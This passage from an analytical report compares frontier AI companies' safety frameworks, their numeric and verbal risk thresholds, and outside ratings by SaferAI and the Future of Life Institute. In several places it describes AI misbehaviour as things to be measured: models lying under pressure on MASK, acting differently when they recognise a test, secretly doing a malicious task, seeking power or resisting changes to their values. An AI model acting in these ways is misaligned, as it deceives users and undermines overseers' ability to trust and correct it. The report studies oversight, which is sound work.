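Anterola and colleagues also conclude that the same capability can meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. But they think both companies have roughly the same harm in mind, large-scale attacks on defended targets. If so, the companies differ more about what evidence they need before acting than about which models are dangerous.

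Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2, from May 2025, described a worrying capability, the power to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. The Frontier Model Forum listed this description among its members' thresholds in a report dated 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic published version 3.0, which omitted the description.

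Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. That is true of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in December 2025 the company also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence and includes a tiered system for evaluating model capabilities. The company would therefore have to place the hypothetical model in a tier under the framework, although its voluntary policy did not require a verdict on it.

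Different definitions of catastrophe may help explain the split. The Responsible Scaling Policy addresses the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic leaves narrower legal definitions to its compliance documents. A wave of thefts from corporate networks could be very costly without being catastrophic in that sense. But someone who read only the voluntary policy could easily conclude that Anthropic had stopped classifying models by cyber risk.

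### The argument for words

Microsoft's framework defends the company's use of qualitative thresholds, saying they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. A definition such as "meaningful uplift to a low-skilled actor" can apply to a chatbot, an agent that runs programs or a type of system that does not exist yet, whereas a required score on a particular test may apply to only one of them.

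Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, named specific tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. When staff replaced these with tasks they considered a stronger test, they risked breaching the policy, because one could read it as requiring a formal amendment first. Anthropic (2026) lists this among several small lapses from the policy's first year, and the company similarly concluded that its rules needed more flexibility. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

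Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, and OpenAI was concerned that the result reflected material the model had seen in training. The company built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. If OpenAI had defined its threshold as a score on the original test, it would have needed to amend its framework or rely on a score it no longer trusted.

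### Could two honest assessors disagree?

If a definition is worded flexibly, two competent people could apply it in good faith to the same test results and disagree about whether a model had breached it. Such a definition barely meets the Seoul text's requirement that it should be possible to assess a breach.

The companies largely concede that judging whether a risk is intolerable is partly subjective. Google DeepMind states that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI's compliance framework relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

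Careful readers have disagreed even about what kind of threshold a company has set, which is a simpler question than whether a given model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum classifies Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues classify the same sentence as a threshold based on outcomes and uplift.

Adding a number to a threshold doesn't necessarily make it clear. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive, which might speed up progress much less. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of improvement. It amended the threshold again in July, after discussion of a case in which progress held steady but would have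 been far slower without AI, and decided that such a case would not count. To its credit, Anthropic made both clarifications publicly and before it had declared the threshold crossed, but its staff and outside readers needed months to establish what the sentence meant.

Vague thresholds can also cause a worse problem than honest disagreement. If the threshold is "meaningful uplift", people may be deciding what counts as meaningful when a finished model is waiting for release. This makes the motivated reasoning that thresholds were meant to prevent more likely.

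The need for flexibility is a better reason to let tests change than to keep them out of the public definition. OpenAI already sets performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose. These companies therefore have more definite triggers than their public wording suggests. Yet the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of its tests. Some secrecy is sensible, since published test questions can end up in a model's training data. A company could still publicly describe each test and the result that would concern it, and replace both when they became outdated, which the Seoul commitments allow.

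METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) pairs a verbal definition with a test. Its cyber tier describes a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. The test is whether the model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR offers the text as an example and does not recommend that particular limit. The test has the same weakness as the simulated network, because solving a challenge is not the same as causing damage. But two assessors who disagreed about whether a model would pass could settle it by running the test.

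## Which companies gave numbers, and what do the numbers measure?

At least seven of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul commitments have put numbers in their safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Magic, Nvidia and Naver. The numbers measure different things, including deaths, test scores and the months between tests. No current framework appears to state both how much harm would be intolerable and what probability of that harm the company would accept.

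Two companies have since removed numbers. xAI (2025) published a death toll and two test scores in August 2025. It changed the death toll in December, and the version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) omits all three figures. Naver (2024) set a testing schedule that no longer appears in Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). Most of the test scores still in force are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026.

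| What it measures | Company | Number | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
| Severity | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Yes |
| Severity | xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | No, replaced in December 2025 |
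| Test score | xAI | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | No, gone by June 2026 |
| Test score | xAI | Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK benchmark | No, gone by June 2026 |
| Test score | Meta | 75% on simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each | Yes |
| Test score | Meta | At least 80% safe responses on the BioTIER benchmark, and 40% under attack | Yes, as an illustration |
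| Test score | Meta | At least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment | Yes, as an illustration |
| Length of task | Meta | Software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | Yes |
| Pace | OpenAI | A generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Yes |
| Pace | Meta | Models master new benchmarks within six months of their release | Yes |
| Judgement | Nvidia | Model risk levels from 1 to 5, hazard scores from 1 to 64 | Yes |
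| Computing power | Meta | 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes |
| Testing schedule | Naver | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase in performance | No, gone by July 2026 |

### Deaths and dollars

OpenAI gives its main severity figures in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework. Harm counts as "severe" there if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition helps determine which dangers the company tracks most closely. OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

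OpenAI's second framework, from May 2026, has a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, which matches the definition in Californian law. When it published this framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would therefore count as severe harm under the second framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

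xAI's original figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion covered weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The company used it to describe which requests from users it was most concerned about. In December 2025 xAI (2025) adopted the Californian definition instead, which starts at 50 people and includes serious injuries.

A death toll makes clear what a company is trying to prevent, and the company can't easily reinterpret it later, because anyone could check after a disaster whether the harm had reached that level. Before release, however, a tester has no deaths to count and must imagine how the model could lead to the harm. Almost any capable model has some conceivable path to 100 deaths, so a company that releases capable models must be accepting some probability of that outcome.

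Meta publishes more test scores than the other companies but describes severity only in words. In its framework, a catastrophic outcome has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects.

### What a test score can settle

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applied to an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This is easy to check: someone puts the questions to the model and counts the answers. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reports a response rate of this type and concludes that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under adversarial attack. But outsiders can't repeat a test on questions they don't have.

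It is much harder to work out what an answer rate of 1 in 20 means for public safety. Suppose each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer. Someone who asked for the same information in 20 different ways would have a 64% chance of getting it at least once:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Someone who needed answers to ten different questions, and had only one attempt at each, would have a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion:

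0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question will probably refuse a close paraphrase of it. Still, the danger at a given answer rate depends on how persistent an attacker is, how quickly the company notices repeated attempts, and whether the answers the attacker gets are the important ones. xAI's limit did not account for these factors.

Meta's example for biological weapons is a score on BioTIER, a set of questions that tests whether a model refuses to give dangerous information. A model above the moderate risk level should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical collection of attacks. It could give unsafe responses to up to 1 question in 5, or 3 in 5 under attack. Meta's limit without an attack is four times xAI's, but the percentages are not comparable because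 the two companies used different questions. Either company could make its limit easier to meet by adding questions that almost any model would refuse.

Meta presents the BioTIER figures as an illustration and may raise them for more dangerous models. It also promises to describe these assessments in a public report, listing the attacks it used and its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders would learn much more from that than from the percentages alone.

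For cyberattacks, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a single target with minimal defences. The company considers ten attempts at each challenge and counts the model as successful if any one of them works. A model that scores below 75% in every category stays at the "moderate or lower" risk level. The ten attempts make this limit stricter than it looks. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded only 13% of the time on a single attempt would reach 75%:

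1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Meta provisionally rates a model as high risk if it reaches the limit, and will not deploy it as planned until Meta has tested it on harder challenges. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or produced a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

This is a good use of a benchmark, because a low score is more informative here than a high one. If testers have tried properly to bring out a model's abilities and it still cannot break into a single weakly defended machine, it is unlikely to defeat a company's security team, though success on such a machine doesn't show whether it could. Meta uses the 75% limit to decide when to investigate further, not to mark the point at which risk becomes intolerable.

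Magic also uses a model's score on a coding benchmark to decide when to begin fuller tests for dangerous abilities. Coding is only loosely related to some of these abilities, such as making biological weapons, so the score is mainly a sign that the model has become more capable in general. According to METR, Magic and xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks much more heavily than most companies did.

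For the risk of losing control of a model, Meta uses the length of a task instead of a percentage. It examines a model more closely once the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. This is easier to picture than a score on an unfamiliar test, but it still measures ability, so Meta has to argue separately that models become harder to control at around that level.

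### How MASK works, and why 1 in 2 needs a reason

xAI and Meta have both set limits on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The test compares what a model says when asked a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie.

Suppose a tester asks a model whether a medicine can damage the liver, and the model says yes. The tester then has it write to a worried customer on behalf of the manufacturer, which wants to sell more of the medicine. If the model now denies the danger, its answer is dishonest because it contradicts what the model appeared to believe. If the model had wrongly said both times that the medicine was harmless, it would have been mistaken but not dishonest. The distinction matters because, as xAI points out, larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest.

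xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the test puts models under pressure to lie, and most ordinary conversations do not. But for the same reason, the figure of one half means little on its own. If the authors of the test had applied less pressure, the same model would have scored better without being any safer.

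xAI did not explain why it chose 1 in 2 over 1 in 5 or 1 in 100. To justify the number, it would have needed to show how lying on this test relates to losing control of a model, and then why the risk is acceptable just below 50% but not just above it. On the first point, the company offered only the general view that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. On the second it offered nothing.

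A blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues goals its developers never intended, with disastrous results. The objection has some merit. A model that lies because a user pressures it may simply be too obliging, whereas the main fear about loss of control is that a model will deceive the people responsible for it in pursuit of its own aims. Still, people can't easily supervise a model whose statements they can't trust, so a very poor score would be worth investigating. MASK could have been a reasonable part of a larger set of tests, and xAI planned to add limits on other benchmarks, but MASK was the only one for which it set a limit on loss of control.

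Even a good score on MASK would not have ruled out dishonesty elsewhere. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The number did make it easier to hold xAI to its word. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it said that the MASK results did not raise serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. A longer version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI's limit contained no exception for coding models. That criticism would have been much harder to make if xAI had promised only to avoid "significant dishonesty".

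Meta sets a minimum of 40% on MASK, but its framework does not specify which score. If it means the share of honest answers, up to 60% of answers could be something else. That would be looser than xAI's old limit if all of those were lies, but perhaps not if many were evasive. Meta also sets a limit of 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test for harmful tendencies in models that act on their own.

Both of Meta's limits apply only once a model passes certain ability tests, such as completing the two-hour software tasks or secretly carrying out a malicious task alongside the one a user requested. This improves on xAI's approach, since dishonesty is more dangerous in a more capable model. But Meta calls its 40% and 50% figures illustrative and does not explain how it chose them.

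### Measuring the pace of progress

OpenAI's numeric threshold for AI that improves itself measures speed. A model reaches the Critical level if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also continue for several months.

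The 2024 baseline is fixed, and calendar time is easy to measure. Agreeing on what counts as a model generation is harder, because a company can release a large advance under a minor version number or a small advance under a new name.

The threshold also takes a long time to confirm. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations in the first three months of the faster pace. Under its framework, the company should halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it waited for this measure, it would halt only after the acceleration it was worried about. For this reason, OpenAI calls the measure a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with an earlier one that has no number, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.

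Meta would consider progress to be accelerating substantially if models mastered new benchmarks within six months of their release. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and science, and with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field over 18 months. An outsider could check this from published results, but the outcome depends partly on how hard the test writers make the benchmarks. Models could master a series of easy benchmarks within six months even if progress weren't accelerating, and a few very hard ones could hide a real acceleration.

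Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year has the same difficulty. All three companies need a unit of progress, and each has chosen a different one. None of the three figures measures harm directly. The companies worry about pace because new dangers could appear faster than people can test for them, but it isn't clear that this begins at twice the normal speed, five times, or any other particular multiple.

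### Numbers that come from judgement

Nvidia's numbers are ratings that its staff assign. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which applies from August 2025, describes two scales. The first gives every model a risk level from 1 to 5, which is the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and how independently it operates. A system that detects objects in a shop might be at level 1, while any frontier model is at level 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities. The level determines who must approve the model. A level 5 model needs approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

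The second scale scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". The other four ratings range from 0.5 to 2, so the highest possible score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. In Nvidia's example, the risk score for a model spreading disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits how often people can use the model and adds a watermark. No combination of ratings in Nvidia's table gives 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. This may be a slip in a template, but it suggests that readers should not treat the scores as precise measurements.

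The formula has two larger problems as a measure of catastrophic risk. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, but not on how many people it affects, so a permanent, sudden injury to one person could get the same severity rating as the same injury to a million people. On the frequency scale, a "high" probability counts for only four times as much as a "very low" one, although the real probabilities could differ by a factor of thousands.

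Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of each risk offers little insight, because people perceive risks differently, and that comparing risks across models is far more valuable. That is a fair defence of using the scores to help engineers decide which problem to work on first. It is less helpful for Commitment II, because ranking risks does not establish which are intolerable. Nvidia says it is not currently developing frontier models, so its level 5 has been mostly hypothetical.

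### When to test, and which models

Naver's numbers determined when the company would test a model. Its first framework called for an assessment of frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. An outsider with access to the company's records could easily check the three-month interval, but the sixfold increase is harder to interpret. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, a model that already scores more than 17% can't improve sixfold. Naver suggested using computing power as an indicator, which avoids this problem but measures what goes into a model instead of what it can do.

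A testing schedule can keep a company from overlooking a dangerous change, but it doesn't define which result would be unacceptable. Naver's new framework focuses on the services in which the company uses AI and classifies their impact as "high" or "low". Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, reported that Naver had replaced a single performance-based standard with criteria that include context. This may suit a company that increasingly combines several models in one product, but Naver no longer gives a date or a performance increase that would require it to test again.

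Meta uses computing power to help decide which models its framework covers. It counts a model as frontier AI if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable than existing ones in a catastrophic risk area. The second condition matters because a developer with better methods could build a dangerous model with less computing power.

### Two companies with the same death toll

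Suppose two AI companies both announce that 100 deaths would be intolerable. The first would release a model as long as the chance of such a disaster was no more than 1 in 10 per year. The second would accept no more than 1 in 100,000. If each company goes up to its limit, the expected deaths per year are:

First company: 100 × 1/10 = 10

Second company: 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001

The first company accepts 10,000 times as much expected harm as the second. Over ten years, it would have a 65% chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the second. The second company's limit is the same as the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for a dam whose collapse would kill 100 people. Both companies could publish the same sentence about 100 deaths, and nobody outside could tell which company was safer.

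Adjectives narrow the range of acceptable probabilities somewhat. In 2025 xAI referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths. Few people would call a 1 in 10 chance trivial, so this wording would probably rule out the first company's policy. It would not settle whether the limit was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, which also differ by a factor of a thousand.

xAI came closest to giving both figures. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it received half marks for expressing its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received none. A month later, xAI's finished framework had a death toll and two rates, which could easily pass for a severity and a probability. But 1 in 20 was the share of restricted questions that a model might answer. It was not the chance that 100 people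 would die, and multiplying the two would have produced a meaningless number.

Two current frameworks refer to both the severity and the probability of harm without publishing a limit. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates both for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI's 2026 framework describes similar estimates, a "margin of security" and risk tiers, but does not set out the tiers. Both companies promise to keep risk at an acceptable level. To judge whether an estimated probability meets that promise, they need some idea of what probability is acceptable, even if they have never written it down.

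A company can choose a limit before it has good estimates of the risk, because the limit is a decision about how much danger to impose on other people. But the Seoul commitments call for thresholds that someone can assess, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 would fail that condition if nobody could estimate the risk to within a factor of a thousand. The company could publish the limit together with the test scores it uses in the meantime, and explain why it believes that a model below those scores is also below the limit.

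## How did outside raters judge the thresholds?

Outside raters gave the frameworks low marks, and one of their main complaints was that companies didn't make clear how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. In July 2026, an expert panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a B- for its framework.

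### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers wanted to establish what each framework commits a company to do, so they read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. They compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, using a standard for AI that three of the researchers had helped to write in 2025.

In that standard, a company first sets a risk tolerance, stated as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, for example a score on a hacking test, and a measurable level of protection that a model needs once it shows that sign. The company explains why a model with this protection would stay within the tolerance, and it stops if it can't achieve the protection.

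The researchers turned the standard into 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. The study scores twelve companies on every criterion, and gives quotations, reasoning and suggestions for each of the 780 scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion for not mentioning the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The remaining steps are 25%, 75% and 90%. Frameworks score lower for saying that the company "may" do something than for saying that it "will".

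The table shows the results alongside the Future of Life Institute's grades for the five companies in both ratings. The institute's grades are more recent and cover some newer versions of the frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis and evaluation | SaferAI, setting a risk tolerance | Future of Life Institute, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% | B- |
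| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% | – |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 3% | – |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% | – |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% | – |

The overall score is a poor guide to the quality of a company's thresholds because most of it measures other things. Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35% of one area, or just under 9% of the total. A company that stated and justified its tolerance perfectly but wrote nothing else would get about the same overall score as Cohere. G42 came third overall, mainly because of its governance, but scored 7% on risk tolerance.

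Anthropic's score of 34% is also hard to judge. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and point out that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their methods. They didn't score a nuclear operator or an airline on the same criteria, so Anthropic's score can't be compared with one from an established industry. Comparisons between AI companies and between criteria are more informative.

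### No company explained its tolerance

All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Most of the marks depend on whether a company defines its tolerance in words, adds probabilities, and expresses the tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Meta did best because it described catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud and scams. Google DeepMind got almost nothing because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it. Every company scored zero for severity multiplied by probability.

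The remaining fifth of the marks depends on how a company set its risk tolerance. SaferAI checked whether the company had consulted the public or used guidance from regulators, and whether it gave reasons for any departure from the risk levels that other industries accept. Eleven companies scored zero on both criteria. Google DeepMind scored 10% on the first because it said it drew on research and information from industry forums. Stelling and colleagues conclude that no company documents a process for setting its risk tolerance.

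Commitment II calls for each company to explain how it decided on its thresholds, with input from trusted actors. SaferAI's criteria differ slightly, since a company could explain its reasoning without holding a consultation or mentioning nuclear power. But the Future of Life Institute found a similar gap when it compared frameworks in late 2025. According to its evidence sheet, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its capability thresholds, and Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Google DeepMind attributed its levels to "ongoing analysis" but didn't publish the details. Its general method is public, but readers can't check how it applied that method to any particular level.

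A useful explanation of a threshold could be as short as the Bureau of Reclamation's, which compares its guideline for dams with a person's ordinary chance of dying in a year. Readers may think the guideline should be stricter, but they can see the reasoning behind it and dispute it.

### What companies could copy from one another

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion. Decision-making, one part of governance, shows how this works. Microsoft scored 75% for naming the people responsible for each risk, G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, several companies scored 75% for their rules on whether to proceed with a model, and Nvidia scored 75% for its plans for handling incidents. The four criteria count equally, so the ceiling is their average:

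(75 + 90 + 75 + 75) / 4 ≈ 79%

The best real company, G42, got 54% for decision-making, because it had the committee but didn't name anyone as responsible for particular risks.

Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. It is 75% for governance, 54% for safeguards, 47% for identifying risks and 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but few companies use them, whereas in risk analysis the problem may be that nobody has developed good methods yet.

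This explanation applies better to measuring risk than to choosing a tolerance. The ceiling for setting a risk tolerance is only 23%, one point above Meta's score, so companies have almost nothing to copy from one another. But a company needs no new science to choose a tolerance or to say whom it consulted, so the low ceiling is probably due to reluctance at least as much as to missing science.

The overall ceiling also doesn't prove that one company could earn the best score on every criterion at once. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as the leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The leaders might learn from those companies, but a company can more easily publish ambitious promises if its models are unlikely to put them to the test.

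### What the expert panel said

The Future of Life Institute relies on the judgement of its panel instead of a formula. For the AI Safety Index of July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. Seven experts then gave letter grades. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who had asked for interoperable thresholds on the day of the Seoul announcement. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual grades confidential.

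For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Google DeepMind's overall safety grade matched its framework grade, while the other four companies' overall grades were lower. Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ represents.

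The panel credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework, including its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers. But the Future of Life Institute found that thresholds across the industry are "rarely quantitative", a weakness that has persisted since earlier editions. The public therefore can't easily tell what evidence would make a company strengthen its safeguards. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones related to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

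The panel was also concerned about who applies the thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of top executives. Several companies had weakened their pledges to pause. More precise thresholds would make it easier to see when a company's leaders had acted against the evidence, but would not prevent them from doing so.

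Some of the panel's judgements are puzzling. The index quotes a complaint that Meta leaves its "thresholds undisclosed", yet Meta's April 2026 framework has more published test scores than any other. The reviewer may have meant that Meta doesn't disclose how much risk it would accept, which would be a fair criticism. Z.ai, which has no published framework, got a D-, only one step below xAI, which has one. According to the index, companies without a framework received some credit for signing safety commitments, so Z.ai may have gained marks for a promise it made in Seoul but hasn't kept. It also benefited from having a dedicated safety team.

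The panel's findings are not fully independent of SaferAI's. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though it left the grading to the panel. If SaferAI's indicators omit something important, both groups of raters may miss it.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI scored Meta higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project run by Zach Stein-Perlman and last updated in September 2025, scores what leading companies do to prevent catastrophes. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind above Meta, both overall and for its framework.

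Stelling and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scope. They scored only what a company promises in its framework, while the other two raters also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of both, but its framework often leaves the company a choice. For example, its safety arguments under the framework "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta made firmer commitments to model how a catastrophe could happen and to look for new risks after release. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, and Google DeepMind scored 13%.

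Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's panel also preferred Google DeepMind when it looked only at frameworks. One reason may be that the panel saw newer versions of both documents. Another is weighting. Google DeepMind beat Meta by 27% to 20% on safeguards but trailed in the other three areas. If SaferAI had given safeguards twice the weight of each other area, the order would have changed:

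Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0%

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8%

The panel praised Google DeepMind for matching its capability levels to specific security levels, which falls partly within this area. It praised Meta's threat modelling but found the company's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Reasonable raters could rank either company first, so a one-point lead in SaferAI's table is no reason to think better of either one.

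### How xAI fell from 57% to 13%

xAI's ratings changed more than any other company's. In October 2024, before it had published even a draft framework, SaferAI placed it last of six companies with a score of 0 out of 5, as Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported for TIME. xAI (2025) then published a draft framework in February 2025. In July a score table from the Future of Life Institute gave the company 57% for setting a risk tolerance. Meta got 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. The table used the same numbered criteria as SaferAI's later study, which rated xAI's final framework of August 2025 and gave it 13%.

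| What the raters scored | July 2025, xAI's draft | SaferAI's later study, final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance in words | 90% | 50% |
| Risk tolerance at least partly in numbers | 75% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability | 50% | 0% |
| Process for setting the tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| **Setting a risk tolerance, combined** | **57%** | **13%** |
| Numeric capability thresholds | 75% | 10% |
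| Policy for halting development | 10% | 50% |

xAI kept its risk tolerance. The death toll of 100 and the phrase "non-trivial risk" appear in both the draft and the final framework, so a deletion is not the explanation.

The final version did drop ten other numbers. Six were limits on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills:

| Test | Limit in the draft | Comparison given in the draft |
|---|---|---|
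| Virology Capabilities Test, practical laboratory questions | 15% | 35.4%, best language models in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio, hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA, correcting laboratory protocols | 50% | 79%, human experts |
| BioLP-bench, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4%, average expert |
| Cybench, professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35%, leading model in 2024 |
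| WMDP-Cyber, hazardous knowledge of cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |

The other four concerned what a model values. xAI wanted separate limits on how strongly a model favours gaining coercive power, gaining non-coercive power, and spreading AI systems similar to itself. It also wanted a minimum score for corrigibility, meaning that a model doesn't try to protect its values from being changed.

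All of these limits were provisional. The draft wrote "X%" for each test limit and gave a number only as an example, and xAI said it would choose the real limits for malicious use in a later version. The final framework kept only the limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, which had also begun as an example, and added one new limit, on how often a model could answer restricted questions.

The loss of the test limits probably explains why xAI's score for numeric capability thresholds fell from 75% to 10%. It explains the lower score for risk tolerance much less well, because the limits were not probabilities of harm.

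The rubric for risk tolerance also changed. In July 2025 companies were rated on whether they had defined their tolerance for "most" risks, while the later study uses "all" risks. This counted against xAI, because its death toll covered malicious use but not loss of control. The new wording doesn't explain why the earlier rating gave xAI half marks for multiplying severity by probability, which xAI had not done. That score was probably too generous. Perhaps the raters accepted "non-trivial risk" as a rough probability, or counted the test limits as part of the tolerance.

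Other scores also changed in ways that the documents don't explain. OpenAI's score for describing capability thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50%, although its framework dates from April 2025, before either rating. xAI's score for its halting policy rose although the wording became weaker. In the draft, the company "would" temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, while in the final version it "may". Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that others can track progress, but the July 2025 scores are not a reliable baseline for measuring it.

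### Did Grok 4 break the draft's limits?

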